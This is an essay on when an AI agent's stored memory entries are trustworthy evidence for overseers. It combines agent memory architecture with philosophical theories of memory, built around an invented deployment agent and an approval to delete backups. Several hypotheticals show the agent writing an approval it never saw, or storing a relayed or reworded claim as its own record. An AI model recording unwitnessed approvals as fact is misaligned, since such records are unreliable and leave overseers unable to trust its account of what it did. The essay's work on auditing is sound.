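# What would make an AI agent's stored record count as genuine memory for oversight purposes

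## What do AI agents store, and why do overseers rely on it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Agents repair software, operate websites and maintain servers, often over many steps. Many of them keep records, which are stored items that describe past events, such as what a test showed, which fix failed, or what a person asked for or allowed.

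The agent uses these records to continue its work. An overseer is a person, team or automated system that checks what the agent did and can correct or stop it. Overseers usually weren't present when the agent acted, so they rely on the records to find out what happened, as they might rely on a witness's recollection. Philosophers have long asked how a person's remembering an event differs from merely having a true description of it, and the same question applies to an agent's records.

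### Why nothing carries over on its own

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, and ordinary use doesn't change them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Because f stays the same after each call, a second prompt can build on the first answer only if something puts that answer into it.

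Users of chat programs don't see this, because the software resends the earlier conversation with every new message. Coding agents work the same way. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the application rebuilds the input for each call from the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, and the full history of messages and tool results. The model processes all of it again, including results that no later step will need.

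That works until the history outgrows the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent working for several days accumulates more observations, tool outputs and reasoning than any fixed window can hold. Whatever drops out of the window is lost to the model unless a copy is stored elsewhere and something brings it back. The same problem arises whenever a new session starts. *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's guide to the memory feature of the hosted service Managed Agents, warns that each session starts with a fresh context by default, and that whatever the agent built up is gone when the session ends. To carry anything across, the developer has to attach a memory store.

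### Four things that go by the name of memory

Engineers use "memory" for several different things, and an overseer who confuses them will look in the wrong place. *Position* (Pink, Wu et al., 2025) sorts the methods for language models into in-context, external and parametric memory. In-context memory is everything in the context window during one call. External memory is the memory store, meaning the files or database outside the model where an agent keeps records from one session to the next. Parametric memory is the weights, which hold whatever the model absorbed in training. That may include what a backup is, but not what an engineer wrote in the team chat last week.

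An overseer also needs the log, which the model does not write. The harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and handles its memory files, records the log automatically. A log line about a deletion at 14:02 comes from the code that carried out the deletion, whereas the model writes any note about it in the memory store. Both may be right, but a model can misread a result or write down something that never happened. A logging routine does not go wrong in that way, though it has gaps, mostly events it was not set up to record.

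These categories overlap. Managed Agents presents the memory store to the agent as a folder, so when the agent reads or writes its notes, the log records ordinary tool use. A harness can also paste part of a log into a prompt, which makes that part current input. The input can also include more than the visible text, because some systems save the model's intermediate computations and reuse them later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which reusing saved computations could lead to different decisions than recomputing them from the same text.

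### The life of a record

Lin and colleagues divide the life of an agent's memory into six phases, from writing to forgetting. Following a single record requires a slightly finer division, which an invented example can illustrate. In this example, a company uses a deployment agent to release new versions of its software and tidy up the servers afterwards. The agent's memory store contains the entry "Dana approved deleting the old backups on 3 March". Dana is the engineer in charge. Notes like this can be ambiguous, since 3 March could be the date of the approval or the deletion. Here, it is the date of the approval.

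The first step is capture, in which the event reaches the agent's input. If Dana typed the approval into a chat that the agent reads, the harness passes the words along. But if Dana said yes in the corridor, the agent has nothing to capture, and any entry about the approval must have come by some other route.

A model then writes the entry, and it need not be the model that did the work. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a background process in Codex, the company's coding agent, that turns a conversation into local memory files after it has been idle for a while. Separate settings determine which model extracts notes from each conversation and which model consolidates them. People can write entries too. For example, Anthropic lets developers fill a store before any agent has run. The wording of a claim can already change at this stage. In a test by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one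 session and the researchers examined the agent in a new one. The claim was sometimes worded more confidently in the stored notes than the user had put it, and when the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

Products differ in how well they protect stored entries. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its notes in plain text files on the user's machine, and the user can edit or delete them at any time, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Managed Agents keeps more history, adding a version for every change to a memory. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version identifies the kind of change and the session, person, service account or access key that made it.

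An entry may not stay as the model wrote it. In consolidation, a model summarises, merges or rewrites records already in the store. Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes how Memory Bank extracts information from a conversation, compares it with existing memories, and may then update or delete some of them. Anthropic calls its own process "dreaming" and launched it as a preview in May 2026. Its announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), describes a scheduled job that goes through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganises the notes, with or without human review. Dreaming puts its results into a new store, so the old wording survives until someone deletes the original, but the new wording may not keep what an overseer needs.

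Retrieval brings the entry back into the model's input, but it can fail. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index file, whichever is less, at the start of every session. The agent opens the other note files only when it needs them. If the approval is on line 230, the agent starts work without it in view, though an overseer who finds it there might assume otherwise. Even an entry that reaches the input may not affect what the model does next.

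Finally, a record's history does not last long after the record is deleted. In Google's service, earlier revisions stay readable for up to 48 hours after the memory is deleted, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*. Anthropic guarantees to keep each version for 30 days after it is written, and longer only for recent versions of memories that still exist. If the deployment agent wrote its entry on 3 March and deleted it on 5 March, an overseer who begins an inquiry on 10 April may find nothing in the store to show that the entry ever existed.

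### What the agent needs and what the overseer needs

The agent reads the approval entry to decide whether to delete the backups, ask Dana, or move on. The overseer wants to reconstruct what happened, decide who was responsible and correct whatever went wrong. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls this reconstruction of behaviour from trustworthy evidence "auditing", and argues that no agent system can be accountable unless its design makes auditing possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

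Actual logs have fallen well short of that. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The entry about Dana records only who approved and when, so an overseer with logs like those may have only the agent's own note to rely on, even though the memory store exists mainly to help the agent work.

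This matters because a fault that doesn't harm the agent's work can make the record useless as evidence. Suppose the agent deleted the backups at 2 p.m. and Dana approved the deletion at 4 p.m. The entry is true, and it is good enough for the agent, which can read it the next morning and see that it doesn't need to ask again. But the entry doesn't show the overseer whether the approval came before the deletion, which is the point in dispute.

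Or suppose the agent never saw an approval, and wrote the entry on the assumption that Dana always approves such requests. If that assumption is right 98 times in 100, the agent will seldom go wrong by relying on it. But the overseer needs to know whether Dana approved one particular deletion, quite possibly one of the two she didn't, because those are the ones people investigate. The note also comes from the system under investigation, so the overseer should treat it with the same caution as an employee's own memo saying the boss had agreed.

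A false record can still help an overseer explain what an agent did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, separate the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that influenced it, and observe that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. If the agent deleted the backups because an entry said Dana had approved, and Dana never did, the entry is worthless as evidence about Dana but still explains the deletion.

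### Provenance and integrity

Provenance is the history of a record, including what it came from, who or what made it, when, and how it has changed. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), written for the web's standards body, similarly defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which can be used to judge how far to trust it. Integrity is narrower. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *data integrity*, defines it as the property that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored.

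A record can have integrity without provenance. If someone loads the approval entry into the store before the agent's first session, using an access key that the whole team shares, nobody can later find out who wrote it or on what basis. A checksum (a short code computed from the content, which changes if the content does) can confirm that the text hasn't changed since it was loaded, but it would do the same for an invented entry.

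Conversely, a record can have complete provenance but have lost its integrity. Suppose the agent writes its note from Dana's chat message, and the chat, session and time are all on file. A week later, a contractor without permission to access the store changes "old backups" to "all backups". The file history records who made the edit and the minute it was made, so the provenance is still complete and shows the loss of integrity.

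*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) limits data integrity to the constancy of data values, excluding the information they represent and the trustworthiness of their source. Lin and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include the preservation of meaning. They describe an authorised summariser that turns a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact, and they count this as an integrity failure. Under NIST's definition it is not one, because the summariser was allowed to make the change. NIST's definition is better for overseers because it separates whether anyone tampered with the record from whether the record still reflects what the user meant.

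A system also has to provide for the two properties at different times. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent state, finds that an audit can trace a past action only if the system recorded provenance as it ran. Without provenance, an auditor can inspect a record's current value but can only guess at its history.

### Suppose the entry is true

Dana did approve the deletion on 3 March, but an overseer who reads only the nine-word entry recording this cannot tell how it reached the store. The agent may have read Dana's message and noted it down, or it may have guessed correctly. A colleague may have typed the entry in on 6 March after asking Dana over lunch. Or a consolidation step may have merged a note that Dana had approved deleting some old test data with another note about backups, when Dana happened to have separately approved deleting the backups too.

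The lucky guess is the clearest failure. The causal theory of memory would exclude it, because on that theory a true description of the past is a memory only if the event produced it in the right way. The colleague's entry is harder to classify, since it does derive from the approval, through Dana's own recollection. The overseer also needs to know that nobody changed the entry without permission, and that any permitted rewriting preserved which backups the approval covered and on what conditions. To explain the deletion, the entry must also have been in the agent's input beforehand and have affected what the agent did.

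Current products help with part of this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. The version history names the session but not the user or access key that started it, and a comment in Anthropic's programming kit describes attribution as "who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible". Google keeps the statement it extracted beside the consolidated one, which could expose the bad merge unless the developer has switched the history off. Labelling the source conversation is optional in Google's product. With either product, the overseer has at best a pointer to a conversation and must still search it for Dana's message. Anthropic keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, so the transcript may be gone before anyone thinks of an inquiry.

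## What does the causal theory of memory require?

An overseer who finds Dana's message in a transcript still has to decide what would connect it to the approval entry in the right way. The best-known account of that connection comes from *Remembering*, a 1966 paper about human memory by the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. They argued that if seeing an accident played no part in producing someone's account of it, that person does not remember what they saw. Many philosophers at the time thought that causes had no place in an analysis of memory. Norman Malcolm had claimed in 1963 that our talk of remembering implies nothing about what causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), Martin and Deutscher's idea has since become philosophical common sense, though philosophers still argue about what kind of causal connection remembering needs, and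 some now deny that it needs one.

### Three conditions

Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote the three conditions that Martin and Deutscher thought a person must meet to remember something:

- Accuracy: the person now represents the past thing, within certain limits of accuracy.
- Experience: if the thing was public, such as a car accident, the person observed it. If it was private, such as an itch, it was the person's own.
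- Causation: the past experience was "operative" in producing a state, or a series of states, that was finally operative in producing the present representation.

Representing the past can mean saying something about it, picturing it, or painting it, so there is no obvious reason why writing a note shouldn't count.

The accuracy condition leaves open how wide the limits are. Sutton and Windhorst point out that this allows borderline cases, and that a court needs a different kind of accuracy from friends who are reminiscing. If Dana approved deleting the old backups and the agent later reports that she approved "clearing out some backups", the report would be accurate enough for a chat but not for an inquiry into which backups the agent had permission to delete.

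The entry that the colleague typed in after asking Dana over lunch fails the experience condition. The agent never saw Dana approve anything, so the entry cannot be its memory of the approval, however reliable the colleague is. Similarly, in Sutton and Windhorst's human example, someone may know from family tradition that a bee stung them at 18 months, and may even say "I remember that I was stung", without remembering the sting.

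The causation condition is the most difficult, starting with the word "operative". Martin and Deutscher call a cause operative if it actually produced the effect, even if something else would have produced the same result in its absence. Such a cause may be necessary or sufficient for its effect, but need not be either. Suppose the agent writes the approval entry from Dana's message, and a separate program would have copied the approval into the store if the agent had failed to. The store would then have held the same nine words without the agent's entry. The agent's reading of the message is still an operative cause of the entry, because it actually produced it.

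Bernecker (2001), in *Russell on Mnemic Causation*, makes a similar point about recall. Bert takes a drug that makes him accept any credible suggestion about his past. He can still remember things unprompted, even though a prompt would have made him say the same thing anyway. But Bernecker applies a stricter standard to forming a memory. Oscar is so depressed that his memory turns every pleasant meeting into an unpleasant one. When a meeting does go badly, his later impression of it is true, and the meeting caused it. Yet he would have had the same impression if the meeting had gone well, so Bernecker denies that he remembers the meeting as unpleasant.

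An agent that writes "approved" whatever Dana replies has Oscar's problem. Her yes caused the entry, but a no would have caused the same entry. So an overseer who follows Bernecker should ask whether the entry would have been different if Dana had refused. When the agent later appears to use the entry, the overseer need only ask whether it drew on that entry or on something else, even if another source was available as a backup.

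### The amnesiac who happens to be right

The causal theory requires a cause because a person can have had an experience and now describe it accurately without remembering it. In *Beyond the causal theory?*, Michaelian and Robins give one of the theory's standard cases. Roger goes to a magic show and later has an accident that wipes out his memory of it. The accident also leaves him prone to inventing stories about his past, and one of these stories happens to match the show in every detail. Roger meets the accuracy and experience conditions, but he is only imagining the show.

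The deployment agent could do the same. Suppose it reads Dana's approval on 3 March, but the session ends before it saves anything. Two days later, a new session opens a form with a field for who authorised the clean-up scheduled for 3 March. Nothing from Dana's message has reached this session, so the model fills in the usual answer, and the store records "Dana approved deleting the old backups on 3 March". The entry is true, and the agent did once see the approval, but the model would have written the same thing if Dana had said no.

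This is worse for an overseer than an ordinary guess because the evidence looks convincing. The overseer can find Dana's message in the old transcript, confirm that the agent received it, and see that the entry matches, even if the message played no part in producing the entry.

### Kent hears his own story

A causal connection isn't enough either. In Martin and Deutscher's most famous case, Kent tells his friend Gray about a car accident he was in. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of that period, so Gray repeats the details to him. Kent later forgets being told but retains the details. His account is accurate, and his experience of the first accident helped cause that account, because Gray learned the details from him. Martin and Deutscher still say that Kent does not remember the first accident.

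Kent has regained lost information about his past from an outside source, which philosophers call relearning. The causal chain is deviant, meaning that it runs from the event to the representation by the wrong route. Martin and Deutscher add a clause about prompting to exclude it. Lai (2024) explains in *Relearning and remembering* that Kent's experience helped to produce the prompt, but did not help to produce his account once Gray had prompted him. By then, Kent retained nothing from the accident for the prompt to act on.

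Suppose the agent reads Dana's message approving the deletion of the backups, saves a note, and mentions the approval in a status update to Priya, another engineer. A faulty migration then empties the memory store. Priya re-enters the approval from the status update, using the access key that the whole team shares. When the agent next starts work, it finds an entry that looks just like its own note. The entry derives from the approval through the agent's own reading of it, but the agent has relearned the approval from Priya. If Dana had approved deleting the backups "once the new copies are verified" and Priya left that condition out, nothing in the store would reveal the omission.

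Lai also quotes a case from Martin and Deutscher that is even closer to an agent's notes. Someone writes a fact in a diary, forgets it completely, and relearns it by reading the diary. They say that such a person often remembers the fact only from the time of reading. If an agent's memory store is a diary in this sense, the agent relearns its past every time it starts work. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to count the store as part of the agent.

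Álvarez's *Remembering and relearning* describes a variant of relearning from the philosopher Sarah Robins. Pete loses his memory of a rollercoaster ride, and Peggy, who sat beside him, tells him about it from her own perspective. Pete has relearned the ride, just as Kent relearned his accident, but the information never passed through Pete. This difference matters to an overseer because Priya's entry is a second witness's account only if she saw Dana's message herself. If she had only the agent's status update, her entry repeats what the agent told her and cannot corroborate it.

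Not everyone accepts that relearning and remembering exclude each other. Álvarez argues that the exclusion rests mainly on intuitions about cases like Kent's, and that several recent theories of memory give no reason of their own to accept it. Lai thinks the difference is one of degree. Neither argument gives an overseer much reason to stop asking whether someone else relayed a record. Robins, whom Álvarez quotes, compares the distinction to that between eyewitness testimony and hearsay. Hearsay is a practical problem under any theory of memory, because each retelling can change the content.

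### Prompts that help and prompts that replace

The clause about prompting is meant to allow reminders. According to Michaelian and Robins, Martin and Deutscher accept that a person can remember with a great deal of outside help, as long as a state the person acquired from the experience is also active. Sutton and Windhorst describe Deutscher's later version of the Kent story, in which the accident begins to come back to Kent as he repeats what Gray told him. Kent does remember in this version and is on the verge of recalling more than Gray supplied, whereas in the original he can only repeat what Gray told him.

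This suggests that it is better to ask an agent open questions. If the overseer asks "Did Dana approve deleting the old backups on 3 March?", the question contains the whole entry, so a yes shows very little. Asking what Dana approved lets the overseer see whether the answer contains details that the question didn't. Those details need checking against the transcript, since a model that has retained nothing can still make some up.

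### The hypnotised spectator

Michaelian and Robins use Roger again for a subtler case. A hypnotist at the magic show leaves him with a lasting susceptibility to suggestion. Later, while Roger is in a suggestible state, his friend Lane describes the show to him, and Roger accepts the description as his own past. The show left a lasting change in Roger, and that change helped produce his account. He may even have a memory trace of the show, a lasting state that could have produced a memory of it. But his account depends on his suggestibility rather than on that trace, and he would have accepted a description of a show that never took place just as readily.

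Something similar can happen to the agent if Dana's message of 3 March also tells it to treat messages from Marco, a contractor, as if they came from her. The agent saves that instruction but not the approval. A week later, Marco writes that Dana approved deleting the old backups on 3 March, and the agent enters this in its memory store. The entry is true, and Dana's message is a cause of it, because without that message the agent would have ignored Marco. But the entry's content comes from Marco. If he had written that Dana approved deleting the customer database, the agent would have entered that instead.

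A provenance record that merely listed Dana's message among the inputs to the entry would therefore mislead an overseer. Remembering requires a connection that explains the entry's content, but the message explains only why the agent was willing to write the entry.

### What a trace has to preserve

To exclude cases like this, Martin and Deutscher require that the state left by the experience be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, to the extent that the person can represent it accurately. The traditional comparison is with a gramophone record, whose grooves correspond to the music. Roger's suggestibility doesn't correspond to anything in the magic show, so it cannot be the trace of the show.

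Malcolm objected that Martin and Deutscher were importing a scientific notion into the everyday concept of memory. Eddy Zemach had the opposite worry, that philosophers would now "dictate to science what to discover in the human brain", as Michaelian and Robins report. Malcolm also doubted that anyone needs traces to explain remembering. De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, recounts Malcolm's example of someone who says that a boat capsized last week and, when asked how they know, answers that they saw it happen. This is a perfectly good causal explanation, but it mentions no process between seeing the event and remembering it. De Brigard replies that such explanations leave many other questions about memory unanswered, and that traces help to answer them.

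This dispute about people hardly arises for an AI agent, because an earlier session can affect a later one only through something stored outside the model, which engineers can usually find and open. They still have to establish whether the item they found is the one that affected the later session.

Bernecker objects to the word "structural". If a trace has to match the structure of an event, then the mind and the world must each have a single natural structure made up of definite elements, which Bernecker finds wholly implausible. It is unclear, for example, how many parts a car accident has. Sutton and Windhorst answer that Martin and Deutscher never asked for a perfect match, and doubted that it makes sense to speak of all the features of a thing. A trace needs only to have at least as many features as the details the person can relate from the experience. According to Deutscher (2017),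 in *Memory*, we remember only to the extent that we retain an analogue of some aspect of the event, and the rest is imagination or inference.

The reply also lets an overseer check a record one detail at a time. The approval entry records who approved, what they approved, and when. If the agent later adds that Dana approved because storage was running low, that reason must have come from somewhere else. The agent could have retained the approval but invented the reason.

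Many philosophers have since given up the structural claim. Michaelian and Robins drop it from their version of the theory and require a trace to be a distinct state with a distinct content. Otherwise nobody could tell the causal chain that leads back to the magic show from the one that leads back to Roger's fifth birthday. The merged entry, which combined an approval for old test data with a note about backups, has this problem. Its causal history includes an approval, but not the one the entry describes. Robins (2012), in *The Constructive Trace Theory of Memory*, goes further and treats the trace as a capacity, acquired from the event, to produce representations of it. On that view, nothing in storage has to resemble the event.

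### Bernecker's unbroken chain

Bernecker excludes relearning by requiring an unbroken chain of traces. The idea goes back to Hume, who held that a distant cause produces its effect through a series of causes, each adjacent to the next. In Kent's case, the second accident destroyed the traces of the first. The traces behind his present account began with Gray's retelling, so what he remembers is what Gray told him. Michaelian and Robins add that Bernecker, in later work, lets a memory lose content but not gain any. Someone who first remembers getting a new bicycle may later remember only getting a gift. Under the same rule, "the old backups" in the agent's store could become "some backups" but not "all backups".

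Robins (2016), in *Contiguity and the causal theory of memory*, objects that this requirement is too weak to prevent relearning and too strong to allow prompting. An unbroken chain could include relearning, since Kent's story passed from Kent to Gray and back again, and somebody had it at every moment. In Priya's case, the chain might even look complete, with a timestamp for Dana's message, the status update and the new entry. Bernecker can answer that the traces have to be Kent's own, but then the ownership of the traces, rather than their continuity, rules out the route through Gray. If a friend mentions a song and you then remember a whole evening, the friend's remark is part of what produced the memory. A rule that kept all outside contributions out of the chain would exclude this prompted memory.

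Robins concludes that a better theory needs a fuller account of remembering, since the account of causation isn't at fault. Relearning and prompting are both ordinary causal relations, and they look wayward only because we want to know what counts as remembering. In a later paper that Lai quotes, Robins proposes that in remembering, the capacity to represent the event stays within the same cognitive system, whereas in relearning, the system loses the capacity and has to reacquire the information. An overseer who accepts this needs a file history that has no gaps and also shows whether the content ever left the agent and came back.

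### The painter who thinks he is making it up

All these cases involve people who seem to remember but don't. Martin and Deutscher also describe someone who remembers without knowing it. A painter sets out to paint an imaginary landscape, and his parents recognise it as the view from a house where the family lived many years before. The painter doesn't recall that time and insists that he invented the scene. Martin and Deutscher hold that he is painting from memory, because the only reasonable explanation of the match is that he once saw the view.

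De Brigard reads this as an inference to the best explanation. A deductive version of the argument would have to assume that remembering requires a cause, which is what Martin and Deutscher want to prove. If De Brigard is right, the strength of the inference depends on how unlikely the match would otherwise be. Nobody paints a particular farmhouse and its trees by luck. But if Dana approves 98 requests in 100, an entry listing a request as approved is very likely to be true anyway, so its truth is hardly any evidence that her message produced it. The overseer would learn more if the entry matched something hard to guess, such as an odd condition Dana attached.

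The philosopher Dorothea Debus draws a different lesson from the painter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Debus holds that a genuine memory must be relevant to what the person believes, meaning that they must be disposed to take it into account when they form judgements about the past. The painter is not disposed to do this, so on Debus's view he does not remember, although the causal link is in place. The encyclopedia suggests in reply that the painter does remember, but without the sense of reliving his own past that usually comes with remembering an event.

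An agent could be in the painter's position if it copied Dana's approval into a file that its instructions tell it to treat as test data. The text would have come from her message in the right way, but the agent would never consult it to find out whether she had approved. Debus would deny that this is a memory. The file would still be just as good as evidence of what Dana said, but an overseer would be wrong to cite it as the agent's reason for deleting the backups.

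### Five conditions on a trace

In more recent terms, the causal theory sets five conditions on a memory trace. Each raises a question about the approval entry.

| Condition | What the theory requires of the trace | Question about the approval entry |
|---|---|---|
| Internality | It is a state or process of the rememberer's own body | Is the memory store part of the agent? |
| Causal link | The experience helped to cause it, and it helps to cause the remembering | Did Dana's message help to produce the entry, and did the entry help to produce the agent's later report? |
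| Content | It represents the event, through parts that stand for things and the way those parts combine | Does the entry itself specify who approved what? |
| Preservation | Its content comes from the experience and passes into the remembering | Which details come from Dana's message, and which did something add later? |
| Reliability | It belongs to a process that gets close enough to the truth often enough | How often are entries like this one right? |

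The content condition requires more than a correlation. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and so carries information about it, but it has no parts that stand for anything. Similarly, a file whose modification time changed on 3 March may indicate that something happened that day, but it doesn't represent Dana approving a deletion.

The strong version of preservation requires that everything in the trace come from the experience and that everything the person remembers come from the trace. The weak version requires this of only some of the content. Philosophers moved to the weak version largely because of psychological evidence that people reconstruct the past when they remember it.

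Reliability is a later addition, which epistemologists developed in the 1970s to deal with beliefs that are true by accident. Let R stand for the system's producing a certain memory, and T for the content of that memory being close enough to the truth, including when and where the event took place. The process is reliable if

P(T | R) > ρ,

where the threshold ρ must itself be higher than the probability of T before anyone consults the memory. An agent that writes "Dana approved" every time will be right 98 times in 100 if Dana approves that often, and it still fails the test, because its entries leave the probability exactly where it was.

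Internality is the hardest condition for an AI agent to meet. It requires a memory trace to be inside the rememberer's body, or inside the model as the body's nearest equivalent. Martin and Deutscher proposed nothing this strict. They imagined creatures that carry their traces in metal boxes and remember as well as people do. If internality is required, nothing in the deployment agent's memory store can be the trace of Dana's approval, even if the agent copied her message word for word.

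## Why do simulationists say that no causal link is needed?

Each version of the causal theory starts from something the event leaves behind. Simulationists think remembering doesn't require it. They hold that remembering is reliably imagining the past, and they leave it to psychologists to find out how often the remembered event helps cause the memory. If they are right, an agent's account of Dana's approval could be a memory even if nothing in it came from her message, as long as the process that produced it usually gives accurate accounts of such things.

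### Remembering as imagining the past

Kourken Michaelian gave the theory its best-known form in a 2016 book, *Mental Time Travel*. Andonovski and Michaelian, in *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, restate the definition. A person remembers an episode when two things are true, and only then:

1. The person is now representing the episode.
2. The representation comes from a properly functioning episodic construction system, whose aim is to represent an episode from their personal past.

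The episodic construction system is the part of the mind that builds representations of particular episodes, whether past, future or merely possible. It functions properly if it tends to produce accurate representations under normal conditions. Michaelian uses "aim" as shorthand for the system's response to a cue, such as the question of how you got home yesterday, and doesn't mean that the system has intentions.

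Neither clause mentions a memory trace or requires the person to have experienced the episode. Andonovski and Michaelian still accept that the system often uses information from the original experience, and they allow that research might show it always does. They would treat that result as a discovery about memory, whereas a causal theorist thinks a representation without such a link cannot be a memory.

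Reliability here is a tendency to be accurate, so even a reliable process can produce a string of errors by bad luck, as Michaelian (2016) points out in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*. Openshaw and Michaelian say in *Reference in remembering* that reliability is also a feature of the particular process at work on a given occasion. So a person who routinely confabulates, producing unfounded stories about the past while believing them, can still genuinely remember something now and then.

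### Remembering what one never experienced

In *The Simulation Theory of Memory and the phenomenology of remembering*, Rivadulla-Duró (2022) uses two invented cases to show how broad the definition is. In one, Felicia goes to the circus at six and later loses all memory of it in an accident. Her brother tells her about the visit. She forgets that he told her, and later imagines the trapeze artist and the smell of popcorn, relying entirely on what he said. A causal theorist would say that she has relearned the visit, as Kent relearned his accident, but on Michaelian's definition she remembers it.

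In the second case, Felicia was two, too young to count as having experienced the circus. She still satisfies the definition, because the visit belongs to her personal past and her brother's account gives a reliable system enough information to represent it.

Michaelian went further in 2022 and dropped the requirement that a remembered episode belong to someone's personal past. Once the theory no longer required people to have experienced what they remember, it was hard to say what made an episode part of their personal past, or why that should matter. Evidence also suggested that the same system represents episodes from outside a person's own life. On the revised theory, a woman can in principle remember her grandparents' experiences in the Second World War, though Andonovski and Michaelian expect detailed and accurate memories of this kind to be extremely rare, partly because people seldom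 have enough good information to construct them.

All these events happened, but a review of the 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that, under the definition, people can also remember events that never happened. Michaelian accepts this and classifies such cases as misremembering.

The colleague who asked Dana over lunch typed in an approval that the agent hadn't witnessed. The causal theory's experience condition therefore rules out that entry as the agent's memory, but the 2022 version of simulationism doesn't require the agent to have been there. Andonovski and Michaelian do say that separating personal from non-personal memories can be useful for practical purposes, such as when a witness testifies in court. An overseer has the same practical reason to ask whether the agent witnessed Dana's approval or only heard about it, even if both count as remembering.

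### What false memories show

Simulationists begin their argument with evidence that people construct their memories during recall, using whatever material is available. In *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, De Brigard describes a 1981 study in which William Brewer and James Treyens asked participants to wait in an office, supposedly while the researchers set up the experiment. The office was actually part of the experiment, and the researchers had filled it with some objects people would expect there, such as a telephone, and others they wouldn't, such as a cowboy hat. In a surprise memory test in another room, participants were more likely to claim they had seen an absent object if it was typical of an office.

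In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell went further and got some people to remember an entire event that had not happened. They gave 24 adults four short accounts of events from their childhoods. Three were true and came from a relative. The fourth was an invented story about getting lost in a shopping mall at around the age of five. After reading the accounts, seven of the 24 (29%) said they remembered the invented event fully or in part. The whole group remembered 49 of the 72 true events (68%).

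People also make less dramatic additions to their memories. They remember parts of a scene that lay just outside their view, include details they heard from others, and sometimes see themselves as an onlooker would have. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists these as part of Michaelian's case, but criticises some of his evidence because it concerns recognition, such as the sense of having seen a word before. Recognising an item on a list is not obviously the same as recalling an episode, and the office study, as De Brigard describes it, has this weakness too.

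A causal theorist can accept these findings and reply that the seven people who "remembered" the shopping mall were not remembering. False memories count against the causal theory only if the same process, working normally, also produces true ones. The office study gives some evidence that it does, because the errors follow a pattern. Someone who assumes that an office contains a telephone will usually be right, so the habit that produces the occasional false memory also helps to fill in many true ones.

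### What shared brain networks show

Simulationists also rely on evidence about the brain. Brain scans show that the default mode network, a set of connected regions that includes the hippocampus, is active both when people remember their own past and when they imagine their future. Brain damage can impair both abilities, as it did in K.C., a patient with amnesia. People need the hippocampus to remember episodes, and patients with damage to it also struggle to imagine new experiences.

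People can imagine next summer's holiday without having experienced it, so the mind must be able to construct an episode from other material. Simulationists infer that it can construct a past episode in the same way. This is plausible, but it is less clear that the result would be a memory. Remembering and imagining could share a process even if only remembering requires a causal link to a past experience.

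Simulationists would answer that a science of memory should sort mental states by the systems that produce them, so if one system does the same thing in both cases, the resulting states are of the same kind even if their histories differ. That may be a good policy for psychologists who want to explain how recall works. But an overseer investigating a deletion wants to know the history of a particular record, and a classification that ignores history is poorly suited to that purpose.

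### Many experiences and many traces

The part of the argument that bears most directly on the causal link concerns how memories mix. Michaelian and Robins set it out in roughly these steps:

1. Several experiences can contribute to a single trace.
2. Several traces can contribute to a single recollection.
3. A recollection may therefore have the right kind of causal link to many events, so a link to one of them doesn't settle that the person is remembering that one.
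4. The share of a recollection's content that comes from the relevant event varies. It may be most of the content, a small part, or none.
5. The same process may be at work in all of these cases.
6. A causal link therefore doesn't mark the difference between genuine and merely apparent memory.

An agent's files can mix events in a similar way. Suppose the deployment agent keeps a note titled "How Dana approves deletions" and revises it after every request. When someone asks about 3 March, the agent combines this note with the server schedule and writes an account of the approval. The account might contain a lot from Dana's message of that day, one phrase from it, or nothing. In each case, the agent used the same process: it searched its files, and the model wrote up what it found.

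The first three steps have good support, though not all researchers agree. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, notes that some scientists still defend the view that each memory trace belongs to one event, and have found some evidence for it. Even if traces mix, the third step shows only that a causal link isn't enough for remembering. A causal theorist could accept this and add another condition.

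The last three steps, which are meant to show that the link isn't necessary, are weaker. Michaelian and Robins describe the claim about a shared process as a bet that researchers will find no interesting difference between recollections caused partly by the event and those not caused by it at all. Even if that bet is correct, the history of a recollection could still matter for other purposes. For example, the agent's software runs the same search whether the note it returns came from Dana's message or from a guess, but only the note from her message is evidence that she approved.

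### Does reliability make the cause redundant?

Another of Michaelian's arguments starts from a weakness in the causal theory. In his example, Smith's memory system is malfunctioning. When asked what he did yesterday, Smith describes a conversation with his wife. A trace of the day supplies the fact that he talked to her, but his faulty system makes up the topic and the place. By chance, both are right. Smith's account is accurate and a genuine trace helped to produce it, yet he hardly seems to be remembering the conversation. This is clearer if the trace supplies only what his wife was wearing.

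A causal theorist who lets people fill in some of a memory's content therefore needs a further condition, and the simplest is that the system producing the memory must be reliable. Michaelian then argues that reliability is enough without a causal link. If people can imagine their future reliably, they can do so without any information from the future events. They may also be able to reliably imagine past events that left no trace.

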